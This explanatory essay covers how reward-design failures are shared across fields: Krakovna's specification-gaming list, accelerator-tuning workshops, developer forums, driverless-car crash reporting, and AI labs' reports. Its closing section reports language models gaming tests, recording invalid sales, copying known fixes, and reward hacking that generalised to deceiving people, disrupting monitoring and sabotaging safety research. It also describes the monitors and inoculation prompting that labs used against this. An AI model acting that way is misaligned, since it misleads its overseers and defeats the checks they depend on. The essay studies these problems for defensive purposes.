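Victoria Krakovna, first author on the 2020 post, published a list of such cases in April 2018. It started with 30 examples, and by the time she reviewed it, people had contributed 20 more through a public form. She estimated that she had spent about 10 hours on it, or 12 minutes per example.

The list took little time to compile because other people had already found and summarised most of the cases. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the list from 2021 or later, credits the source of most entries. Fourteen of its 62 entries come from Joel Lehman and colleagues' 2018 collection of surprises in digital evolution, where programs breed and select other programs. It credits ten entries to a web page by the writer Gwern Branwen and two to a February 2018 essay by the researcher Alex Irpan on why deep reinforcement learning is hard. It also credits Catherine Olsson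 and Stuart Armstrong, who had gathered examples too.

Krakovna thought the list spread because it was fun, up to date and comprehensive, used a standard format and let people contribute. The list also helped her in arguments. People who hear about one case often reply that the designer should simply close that loophole, but that reply is much less convincing after 50 cases. Readers told her they valued having real examples.

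The fifty cases show that loopholes take many forms, which was her point. But the list leaves out reward functions that worked, so nobody can use it to estimate how often reward functions fail.

### What an entry leaves out

Each entry has space for a title, a description, a video or image, the original authors, their publication and whoever passed the case on, with links. The boat's description is a single 16-word sentence that doesn't mention the 20 percent, the scoring rules or OpenAI's suggested remedies.

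The list has no column for the repair, the cost or how often the behaviour occurred. Frequency is the least serious omission, because one case is enough to prove that a loophole exists. The missing repair matters more. If the delivery company submitted a report on its circling robot, another firm would learn that rewarding a robot for reaching checkpoints is risky, but not that potential-based shaping removes the incentive to circle.

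A few descriptions of failures include an attempted repair. In one case, a researcher wanted to stop digital organisms from copying themselves too quickly, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to "play dead" during the test. When he randomized the test conditions, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some still passed. Anyone designing a test for a learning system would benefit from knowing about the second failure as well as the first.

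The list is alphabetical and has no column for the type of mistake, so readers have to find the patterns themselves. At least seven entries describe a learner that repeatedly collects the same small reward. They include the boat, the 1998 bicycle that rode in circles, and a football robot that vibrated against the ball because its designers had rewarded touching it. Another five involve rewards learned from people's judgements, which was the second remedy OpenAI proposed. In one of these, a robot hand moved between the camera and an object, which made it look to the person judging it as if it were holding the object.

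The quality of the evidence also varies. Many entries cite published papers, but the entry on a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper sensors cites a social media post. About 25 of the 62 cases come from evolutionary programs rather than reinforcement learning, and only a few involve a physical machine.

The list also seems to be growing more slowly. Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples in April 2020, and the copy contains 62, the newest from 2021, though the live list may have grown since. Newer collections, such as *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate*, focus on language models.

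### Papers, code and essays

Conference papers describe methods in far more detail than a list can, but researchers usually need a positive result to get one accepted. Failures therefore tend to appear inside papers about successes. *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, has a section on how their agent cheated. While learning to play inside a neural network's imitation of a video game, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting.

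A personal essay can bring a failure reported in a paper to a wider audience. A 2017 paper on learning manipulation tasks efficiently described a robot arm that flipped a red block instead of stacking it. The example reached Krakovna's list through Irpan's essay, and Krakovna and colleagues then made it the main example in their post. An essayist needs no new result or reviewer's approval to do this, but nobody checks the essay before it appears.

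Workshops accept smaller and less finished work than the main conferences do. The series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, which began in 2020, invites studies of ideas that should have worked but didn't. A workshop paper usually does less for a researcher's career than a conference paper, so a team with a failed project has a reason to move on without writing it up.

Reinforcement learning has had its own meeting, the Reinforcement Learning Conference, since 2024. According to the references in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the Assistax simulator of robot carers appeared at one of its workshops in 2025. The BIRD researchers then ran Assistax and found a policy that pressed dangerously hard on a simulated patient. They could not have found this by reading about the simulator without running its code.

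Shared code also gives people a place to report faults. In 2018 a user of OpenAI Gym, a popular collection of simulated tasks, reported that a robot arm trained to slide a block across a table had moved the table instead. Anyone who uses that task can find the report next to the code, but people building other simulators have no reason to look there. This case reached a wider audience only through Krakovna's list.

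### How accelerator laboratories pool their practice

A particle accelerator uses magnets and electric fields to steer and speed up a beam of particles. Operators often tune the settings by hand, and some machines need this every week. Several laboratories have tried using reinforcement learning to do this tuning, and since 2023 they have met as the Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Accelerators (RL4AA) Collaboration.

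About 30 people attended the first workshop, in Karlsruhe. It included introductory lectures, a programming tutorial based on a real accelerator, and guided discussions that the organisers planned to publish as proceedings. A few months later, the group opened an online chat server for questions and new papers.

More than 50 people from over 10 countries came to the second workshop, in Salzburg in 2024. Felix Berkenkamp of Bosch gave one keynote. Raffin, who works on robots, gave the other, on how to design an experiment, add safety layers and troubleshoot common problems. He put his slides online, so people who weren't there could read his advice.

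Almost 80 people attended RL4AA'25 in Hamburg, according to the RL4AA Collaboration's *RL4AA'25 at DESY in Hamburg was a blast! Thank you everyone!* (2025). The event's timetable (2025) set aside three hours over two days for teams to work on a shared problem, and another hour on the third day for the results.

The latest workshop was planned for Liverpool from 30 March to 1 April 2026. The RL4AA Collaboration's *What is RL4AA'26?* describes a free event with introductory lectures on the first day and slots for student talks. The scientific organisers came from CERN, the University of Salzburg, the German accelerator laboratory DESY, and the American laboratories Argonne and Jefferson. They invited work from outside the field on safety, partial sensing and sim-to-real transfer.

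The organisers planned to put newcomers and experienced people in the same teams for the coding challenge. This may be the most useful part for a beginner, because papers seldom describe how someone worked out why a learning agent did nothing, and a newcomer sitting next to an expert can watch them do it.

The group's website also includes research results. A team from DESY and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology compared a policy trained in advance by reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next setting. The trained policy usually did better on a routine task at a real accelerator. The team published criteria for choosing between the two methods, which other laboratories can use to decide when not to use reinforcement learning.

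Two other results on the site are successes. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences report that a policy trained in simulation corrected a beam's path in a tenth of the time human experts needed. At CERN, a learning algorithm learned to control a beam with 10 adjustable quantities in only a few interactions.

The workshops can't have contributed much to these three results, because all of them appeared within about four months of the first meeting. The evidence that the group has grown is much stronger than the evidence that it has helped its members' accelerators run better. Its public output is mostly announcements, slides and positive findings, so if members discuss their failures at the workshops or in the chat, few outsiders will hear about them.

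Still, this is a good model for other fields. The laboratories have similar machines and problems, and they don't sell competing products. People also take their experience with them when they change jobs. Andrea Santamaria Garcia, who worked on the comparison in Karlsruhe, chaired the Liverpool workshop after moving to a new university.

### What developers ask and get wrong

Many people who use reinforcement learning never go to a workshop and instead ask for help on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021), in *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, found that for 1,743 of 2,072 questions (84 percent), the person asking had not accepted any answer as correct.

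That figure exaggerates the problem. Nikanjam and colleagues read a sample of 207 of these questions and found that 32 percent had a helpful reply that nobody had marked as accepted. Another 20 percent were about basic concepts. For questions with an accepted answer, the median wait was about 13 hours.

Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, found that 70 percent of the questions they collected had no accepted answer, and they sorted the other 927 by topic. The most common difficulties were understanding the theory, using software libraries correctly and turning a problem into a reinforcement learning task. They also surveyed 65 developers, and at least 45 percent had met 18 of the 21 difficulties on the researchers' list.

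Stack Overflow probably overrepresents beginners. Of the questions about particular algorithms, 28 percent concerned Q-learning, which most introductory courses teach, and only 2.6 percent concerned PPO, which many robotics teams use. The survey should be closer to working practice, but its 65 respondents came from 2,531 collected email addresses, and developers with problems to report may have been more likely to reply.

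Forum answers can also oversimplify a lesson. When one developer's program wasn't learning, the accepted answer gave a discount factor of 1 as the cause. That may have been right for this program, but a reader who concluded that a discount factor of 1 is always wrong would miss Knox's distinction between discounting for learning and discounting for scoring.

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, looked for mistakes that people make when they use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own algorithms. They started with 2,787 posts and code changes from Stack Overflow, two related sites and GitHub. Several of the faults they found were in reward functions. Some didn't cover everything the learner might do, and others gave rewards too rarely.

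One fault was a shaping potential that its developer had not set to zero at the end of a run. This suggests that some developers don't know about the remedy Grześ published in 2017, although the mistake could be older than his paper. It also suggests that the forums can work, because somebody had recognised the fault. The researchers kept only questions with accepted answers and code changes that developers had described as fixes.

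All three studies left out unanswered questions, so they probably missed some of the hardest problems. They also can't show how common any fault is, because developers don't post about mistakes they haven't noticed, and they might not notice a reward function that subtly encourages the wrong behaviour.

### Attention and changed practice

Citations, teaching exercises and full workshops are evidence that people have heard a lesson, but checking whether they have acted on it requires looking at the reward functions they write. The driving papers that Knox and colleagues audited all came out after OpenAI's post about the boat and long after the bicycle example, yet they still commonly used shaping rewards without the 1999 safeguard.

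Researchers who study reward design provide better examples. Booth and colleagues published the reward functions that experts had written for the game Hungry Thirsty. Muslimani and colleagues used that collection and the same game to test whether their coefficient helped people choose reward functions better. They could start from real mistakes because the earlier team had shared its data as well as its conclusions.

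Two of the groups that studied faults in developers' code also turned their findings into software. Nikanjam and colleagues wrote a program that searches code for the 11 types of fault they had identified. On 21 faulty programs, it found 75 percent of the faults and raised no false alarms, but 15 of those programs were artificial, with faults the researchers had inserted from their own list.

Thomas and colleagues used their catalogue to check how well test scenarios detect faults. Their tool deliberately adds a known type of fault to a training program, and a good set of scenarios should distinguish the faulty learner from one without the fault. If the delivery company's test routes can't do that, the company needs better ones. The tool covers eight kinds of change, and in trials on four simulated tasks, it separated strong sets of tests from weak ones.

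I find building a lesson into shared code the most promising way to pass it on, because developers don't have to remember the original failure. A shared library could set the final potential to zero automatically, so that even developers who had never heard of Grześ would avoid the fault. But a library can spread a hidden choice just as easily. Anyone who copied the published examples for SAC also copied a random start that the paper didn't mention.

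## Why do driverless-car companies keep safety lessons to themselves?

Driverless-car companies record far more crashes and near misses than any university laboratory, but they publish very few of them. The evidence on why covers autonomous driving in general, regardless of how the companies trained the software. It still matters for reinforcement learning, because engineers can turn a crash or near miss into a test scenario, and because some crashes show what a reward function left out.

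Suppose a company's simulator ends every run when the car hits something, as the delivery robot's does. Nothing the car does after the collision can affect the return, so the policy never learns whether to stay put or pull over when an injured person is lying in front of it. The designers may not notice this gap until they see a recording of a real crash. Another company that ends its runs the same way has the same gap and needs that recording too, or at least a description of it.

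### Twelve interviews

In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people who work with crash and near-miss data why companies share so little of it. Each came from a different organisation. Six worked for established carmakers and suppliers, and six, including a university professor, came from the specialised autonomous-driving side. The interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks because companies' secrecy made open recruitment difficult.

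The interviewees all agreed that sharing would help. One said it was wasteful for so many companies to drive cars around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data.

The main obstacle, in their view, is that crash data also shows how a company works. Raw recordings carry no labels, so a team has to decide what counts as dangerous and then search an enormous amount of video and sensor readings for it. One interviewee's team looked for people lying on the ground, because that is where a serious collision usually leaves a cyclist or motorcyclist. A competitor that received those clips could learn the search method. It might also work out how the company designs its sensors, and some recordings come from prototypes that never reached production.

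Crash data can also expose weaknesses. Another interviewee described reviewing every image a model had failed on, working out why, adding similar images to the training set and testing again. Anyone who saw the resulting dataset could infer many of the car's faults.

The other obstacle is competition. Interviewees accepted that road safety is a public good but regarded the knowledge of how to achieve it as company property. That knowledge is expensive to produce. One company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label its data. Many interviewees also thought their own company was ahead in some area, such as labelling or choosing what the cars record.

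Companies don't want to be the first to share safety lessons because doing so can put them behind their rivals. Suppose two companies each know of ten dangerous situations that the other has missed. If both share, each can test its cars on twenty. If only one shares, its rival can test on twenty while it can still test on only ten. A company that competes on safety therefore does better by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does, even though both companies' passengers would be safer if both shared.

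None of the interviewees reported using outside crash or near-miss data to design their cars. They used public datasets mostly for publicity, training and benchmarks.

Twelve people can't show how common these views are. People who agree to such an interview may be more open than their colleagues, and Sandhaus and colleagues acknowledge that the sample gives a Western view. The participants were engineers, researchers and technical managers, not the lawyers and executives who would normally approve a release of crash data, so their accounts are better evidence of what the data would reveal than of why a company refuses to share it. For example, they thought privacy problems could be overcome, but a company lawyer might disagree.

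### Sharing the situation without the recording

Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating the dangerous situation from the data that a company collected about it. For instance, a company could publish two sentences:

"A car is travelling at 30 km/h on a wet road. A cyclist falls into its path from behind a parked van, 12 m ahead."

A rival could use this to test its own car while learning almost nothing about the company's cameras or neural networks. The delivery robot's stopping-distance formula, D = vt + v²/(2a), also applies here. At 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in 9.1 m on a dry road. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.8 m and hits the cyclist. A company that had tested only on dry roads would learn that its car must approach parked vans more slowly in the rain. It could then check whether its reward function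 gives the car any incentive to do so.

In Kelley (2025), *Why companies don't share AV crash data*, Sandhaus compares such cases to exam questions that other companies' cars would also have to pass. His co-author Qian Yang imagines a government agency running a virtual city as a testing ground, where companies would contribute cases their own cars have probably passed.

This gives companies a reason to contribute, but also a reason to hold back any case their own car fails. Other companies could learn the most from those cases. A company could submit such a case after fixing the fault, so others would still learn from it, but later.

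One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which several companies each train a shared model on their own recordings and exchange the changes to its weights but not the recordings. This could make every company's software better at recognising a fallen cyclist. But engineers can't tell from the changed weights what another company learned, so this would do little to help anyone correct a reward function.

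Universities could also act as intermediaries. Several interviewees were more willing to share data with academics, because it would help their company's reputation and expose less to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues say academics should refuse any agreement that doesn't include a commitment to publish adequate data. That would protect other researchers' access but might scare off the cautious companies the arrangement is meant to attract.

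The researchers did not test any of these proposals.

### What companies have to report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version of the rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from the date of issue. It applies if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The order also covers some driver-assistance systems, but the table shows only the rules for self-driving cars.

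| Event on a public road | When the company must report it |
|---|---|
| A crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian or cyclist, sets off an airbag or leads to a tow | Within five days of learning about it |
| Any other crash likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage | By the 15th of the following month |
| A crash with less damage, if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | By the 15th of the following month |
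| A near miss with no impact | Never |

The last row follows from the definition of a crash, which requires a physical impact. A company doesn't have to report that its car stopped 10 cm from a child, but it does have to report that its car swerved and caused another vehicle to hit a wall. NHTSA says it will consider information about incidents without a crash, but the order doesn't require companies to send any. Yet near misses can be particularly useful for improving a reward function, as in He and Dragan's driving tests.

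Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. These are probably the items that another company's engineers would most like to read. Companies must also update earlier reports when they learn something important about any of nine items, such as damage or the car's movement before the crash, but none of the nine concerns how the company trained the software.

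These choices suit the order's purpose, which is to find defects that might require a recall. An investigator who needs more detail can ask the company for it, but a rival's engineer can't. A company that fails to report properly risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 version reduced the reporting work for companies. NHTSA extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five. It explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline meant companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. It also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. In 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years.

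California has had its own rules for longer. Since 2014, the state has required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report every collision that causes injury or any amount of damage, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

California has also asked companies to report disengagements, which occur when a car's automation switches off or a human driver takes over. techyes' *Nhtsa autonomous vehicle crash report data*, which appears to reproduce a 2021 article, describes a requirement to list miles driven as well, though the details may have changed since then. Disengagements are the closest thing in these rules to near misses, but their number is hard to interpret because a cautious test driver takes over more often than a relaxed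 one, and a company can lower its figure by testing on empty roads.

NHTSA also proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which companies would have disclosed more in return for possible exemptions from vehicle rules. It withdrew the proposal in June 2026 because it expected few companies to join. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes an industry group warning that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be compulsory. The companies' response fits what the interviewees said about incentives, since even the prospect of exemptions was not enough to attract them.

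### Ten crashes in how many miles?

Readers can learn little about safety from a crash count unless they also know how far the cars drove. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) ran into this problem in *Rise of the machines* when they compared automated cars with human drivers for IIHS. Among crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, they found 89 involving Waymo cars, 50 involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars.

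Waymo's cars were driving without a human supervisor in 64 of its 89 crashes, and they covered about 50 million miles in that mode. The rate is therefore

64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

Using all 89 crashes would give 1.78, but that would be a mistake, because the 50 million miles leave out supervised driving.

Zoox did not publish its mileage. If its cars drove 20 million miles, 10 crashes would mean a rate of 0.5 per million miles, much lower than Waymo's. If they drove 1 million, the rate would be 10 per million, about eight times as high as Waymo's. Zoox's rate would equal Waymo's at 7.8 million miles. Even if Zoox published its total mileage, researchers would need to know how many of the miles and crashes involved a human supervisor.

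Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) describes Waymo as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Using those figures, IIHS researchers calculated that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

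The researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records and then discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because, for example, the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. NHTSA also warns that the totals in some of its charts exceed the number of crashes, partly because several companies can report the same crash.

The researchers then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a person would have reported, because about half of all crashes by human drivers never reach the police. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but not one where somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. They kept 22 percent of the crashes. The rules are sensible, but a broader definition would have raised Waymo's crash rate.

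IIHS concluded that the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. It wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage and to record injuries on the same scales as other crash databases. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, Waymo supports fuller reporting and the industry's trade association has recommended a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress.

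Better mileage data would show which company's cars crash more often, but not what the company with the worse record should fix. Publishing mileage therefore can't replace sharing what happened in individual crashes.

### How aviation collects near misses

In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report their own mistakes and close calls in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run the system since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports, look for hazards and send warnings to the people who can deal with them.

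If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive any fine or licence suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Sandhaus and colleagues point to aviation's non-punitive reporting, standard formats and clear rules about who manages the information. They also mention flight data monitoring, in which airlines study recordings from routine flights as well as accidents.

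Driving lacks several conditions that make this work. A pilot who reports a close call protects their own licence, but an engineer who finds a near miss in a driverless car's log has no similar reason to report it, and the log belongs to the employer. NASA can't punish anyone, whereas companies report car crashes to the agency that can fine them and order a recall. Aircraft crews also share airports and procedures, so a report about a confusing runway sign is immediately useful to other airlines. Driverless cars share roads, but Sandhaus told Kelley that their makers have surprisingly different datasets and little knowledge in common.

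Under a similar system for driverless cars, companies could send near-miss scenarios to an independent body, and regulators would promise not to use those reports to punish them. Crash reports could stay compulsory and public. Voluntary reports still wouldn't show how often near misses occur, because a rise in reports might only mean that companies had become more willing to submit them.

### What general AI incident databases record

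The AI Incident Database accepts events that nearly caused harm as well as those that did. Sandhaus and colleagues cite one of its entries, about Cruise cars that allegedly behaved dangerously near pedestrians. But the database relies mainly on news reports. It leaves out near misses recorded only in the car's own log, and others usually appear only if somebody outside the company notices them and a journalist writes about them.

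The basic entry has no standard place for the training method or the reward function. Some entries also classify the technical cause. The entry on the boat race does, but OpenAI had already published that cause. Newspapers seldom explain how the company trained the software in a car that crashed, so a person classifying the crash can only guess whether the reward function was at fault.

### The companies' case

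Companies have good reason to be careful, because a recording of a crash can become evidence in court. A recording of a near miss may be even more damaging, because it can show that the company knew about a fault before anyone got hurt. One interviewee told Sandhaus and colleagues that many rare events involve illegal actions by drivers, who might withdraw permission to collect data if companies shared it. Legal protection for near-miss reports, as in aviation, would remove part of the risk.

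Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing video than to sharing a written scenario. The two sentences about the fallen cyclist, for example, raise almost no privacy problem. Most interviewees said that their companies already blurred faces or took similar steps. But in 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the digital-rights group EFF doubted that anyone could reliably anonymise the recordings of whole fleets. It still wanted companies to share sensor data from the moments before collisions and from occasions when a safety driver had to take over, and it suggested contracts forbidding recipients to identify people.

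The cost of preparing data also depends on what companies have to share. A company that pays hundreds of people to find and label rare events may do less of that work if it has to give the results to rivals. Mileage is much cheaper to report, because any company that services its cars should already know how far they have driven. Even the federal crash reports take only an estimated 19,208 hours a year across all companies, or about ten full-time jobs.

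Companies also worry, with some justification, that the public will misread the figures. Until the 2025 changes, scraping a car's underside while turning into a car park counted as a crash. Driverless cars also carry expensive sensors, so a small bump can exceed the damage limit. If a newspaper ranked companies by the number of crashes in the IIHS study, Waymo, with 89, would look almost nine times as dangerous as Zoox, with 10. Readers can't correct that impression until Zoox, like Waymo, publishes its mileage.

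## How do AI laboratories share lessons about reward hacking and agent incidents?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen team have all published accounts of language models that cheated during training or testing, although AI laboratories, like car companies, have commercial reasons to keep their failures private. Some of these accounts include a remedy that another laboratory could try.

### Rewards from software tests

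Developers often train coding agents on bugs that people have already fixed in public projects. They restore each project to its state before the repair and ask the agent to fix the bug. The agent typically earns a reward only if the project then passes a set of automated tests. The Qwen team says in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that it accepts a task only if the tests fail on the faulty project and pass on the repaired one.

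*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and recommends test results as the main reward for most tasks where the code can run. Tests give a clear answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but they check only a few examples.

Suppose the delivery company asks an agent to write a program that calculates the robot's stopping distance. The tests expect 0.35 m at a speed of 1 m/s and 1.2 m at 2 m/s. The agent could write a program that uses the formula, or one that returns 0.35 for a speed of 1, 1.2 for a speed of 2, and 0 for anything else. Both programs pass the tests, but at 1.5 m/s the robot needs 0.71 m to stop and the second program returns 0.

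An agent can also alter the tests, or find the original fix online and copy it. Copied code may work perfectly, so the developers can't detect the copying from the result. But the training has rewarded the agent for finding an existing answer, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Tests can also reject good work. The Qwen team found tasks whose instructions referred to private discussions, and tests that required a spelling mistake in the output. An agent that does such a task sensibly gets no reward, so training reinforces whatever trick passes the test.

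### Eight opportunities to cheat

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight situations in which a language model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model is a salesperson who has a quota of $485,000 and has sold $440,000 so far. The day's emails contain only one valid sale, worth $30,024, so the model can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague.

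In another situation, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the scoring program checks only the format of the summaries. Two coding situations include a test whose expected answer is wrong.

All the leading models tested cheated at least occasionally in most of the situations. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Their developers have since released newer models, so this ranking is a poor guide to choosing a model now.

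The paper's evidence about training should stay relevant for longer. The researchers compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The second model cheated more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. A model that had cheated in 20 percent of runs, for example, would then cheat in 26 to 54 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding situations and 43 percent in the others, which makes sense because the training had included many coding problems.

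Some of the increase probably reflects greater skill. The earlier models had trouble with the more complicated tasks and sometimes didn't get far enough to cheat.

Two simple instructions reduced cheating, but not everywhere. When the researchers told models to skip any summary they couldn't write, cheating on that task fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 percent. Letting models opt out in a similar way worked less well in the coding situations. Forbidding the specific trick almost eliminated cheating in the sales task, but developers can only forbid tricks they have thought of. The original sales instructions had only told the model to "avoid" some kinds of sale, so some of the measured cheating may have been the model interpreting a vague rule loosely.

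### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so it is likely to emphasise worrying results, but Rogero links to the original documents and describes their disagreement openly.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general pattern, except in Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding tasks, found that more capable models generally cheated less. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, so it did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do.

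Differences in task difficulty might explain much of this. Rogero cites work by Kunvar Thaman, who found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. A strong model can finish an easy task honestly while a weak one gets stuck and looks for a trick. If neither can do the task, the strong model is more likely to find a trick that works. To separate ability from willingness to cheat, researchers would need to match the tasks to each model's ability so that they are equally hard for every model.

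People also disagree about what counts as cheating. In Cursor's review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, another AI model classified 63 percent of the successful ones as having retrieved a known solution. Using an existing fix is usually good practice for a software engineer, but it is a problem when the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can work out a fix itself.

### Telling a model that it may cheat

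In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. According to Rogero, they found that a model that learned to hack its rewards also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

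This is more serious than the delivery robot's circling, because nobody expects a robot that circles to start deceiving its owner as well.

The remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. If the model then exploits a faulty test, it is following its instructions, so the training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. Developers can still see which tests need repair. Rogero reports that inoculation prompting worked better than training on human feedback.

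It has clear limits. Researchers don't understand well why it works, and Rogero cites a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues as evidence of gaps. According to its title, common remedies can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. Anthropic's researchers recommend using the method alongside other protections. The method leaves the faulty test in place, so the model still earns rewards for work it hasn't done. It is useless for a policy like the delivery robot's, which can't read instructions.

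### Why a chatbot kept mentioning goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious failure with a better-documented cause. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent, and it rose again with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had trained with a reward for playful, nerdy language. That personality produced 2.5 percent of all answers but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI checked this reward by comparing answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Answers with either word tended to score higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

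This is similar to Knox and colleagues' check for loopholes in driving rewards, but the comparison is less exact because the creature answers also varied in other ways.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate in training samples without that personality, and OpenAI then used some of the model's own answers as examples for further training. The company retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product telling the model to stop.

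The post doesn't include results from a model trained entirely after the repair, so its evidence for the cause is stronger than its evidence for the remedy. It also shows how a fault that is found late can carry over into the next model. The word "goblin" did no harm, but if a reward slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, that behaviour could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice than an unusual word.

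### Blocking shortcuts in coding tasks

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the Qwen team's first remedy for agents looking up repairs online. The training tasks came from public projects, and the team had removed information about later repairs from the agents' copies. As training went on, agents found other ways to retrieve the repairs from the internet. Agents needed internet access to install software and read documentation, so the team couldn't switch it off completely. Instead, the team blocked commands that looked like attempts to reach the original project and told the agent why.

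After inspecting trajectories by hand, the team concluded that the cheating had been "effectively eliminated". But a few months later, *The Verification Horizon* described earlier protections as insufficient on their own, because better agents may discover shortcuts that people haven't anticipated. Its experiments used a different model, so they don't show that the blocking rule had failed.

The new remedy was a monitor that reads the agent's commands, internet access and file changes throughout each run. The agent loses reward if the monitor recognises a forbidden shortcut. Another AI agent periodically reviews recent runs for new shortcuts, and the team adds recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three sets of coding tasks.

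| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. Somebody who looked only at test results would conclude that the monitor had made the agent worse. A laboratory that competes on benchmark scores could therefore fall behind its rivals by adopting the monitor, unless they do the same or the people who run the benchmark also check for shortcuts.

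The same monitor defines the offence, penalises it in training and counts it afterwards, which weakens this result. If the agent learned a shortcut that the monitor doesn't detect, the run would count as clean. A fairer test would use a second monitor that wasn't used in training, or have people read a sample of the runs counted as clean. The separate verification team in AMLAS-RL is a similar safeguard.

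The Qwen team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as an agent improves. This is compatible with Booth and colleagues' advice to keep the task reward fixed, as long as the laboratory changes only the training reward. If an agent exploits the task reward too, the laboratory has to repair that reward and rescore earlier agents.

### Where the remedies went

The easiest lesson to trace from one group to another began as a bug report. In 2025, Jacob Kahn reported on the public page for SWE-bench, a popular set of coding tasks, that the agents' copies of software projects contained loopholes. The Qwen team cites a related fix on the same site and used what it calls standard protections. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a redesign of a harder benchmark, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of cheating by coding models, both cite Kahn's original report.

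But the older version of that harder benchmark needed its own fault report in 2026, so the earlier fix hadn't solved the problem everywhere. Public fault reports work well here partly because many laboratories use the same tasks.

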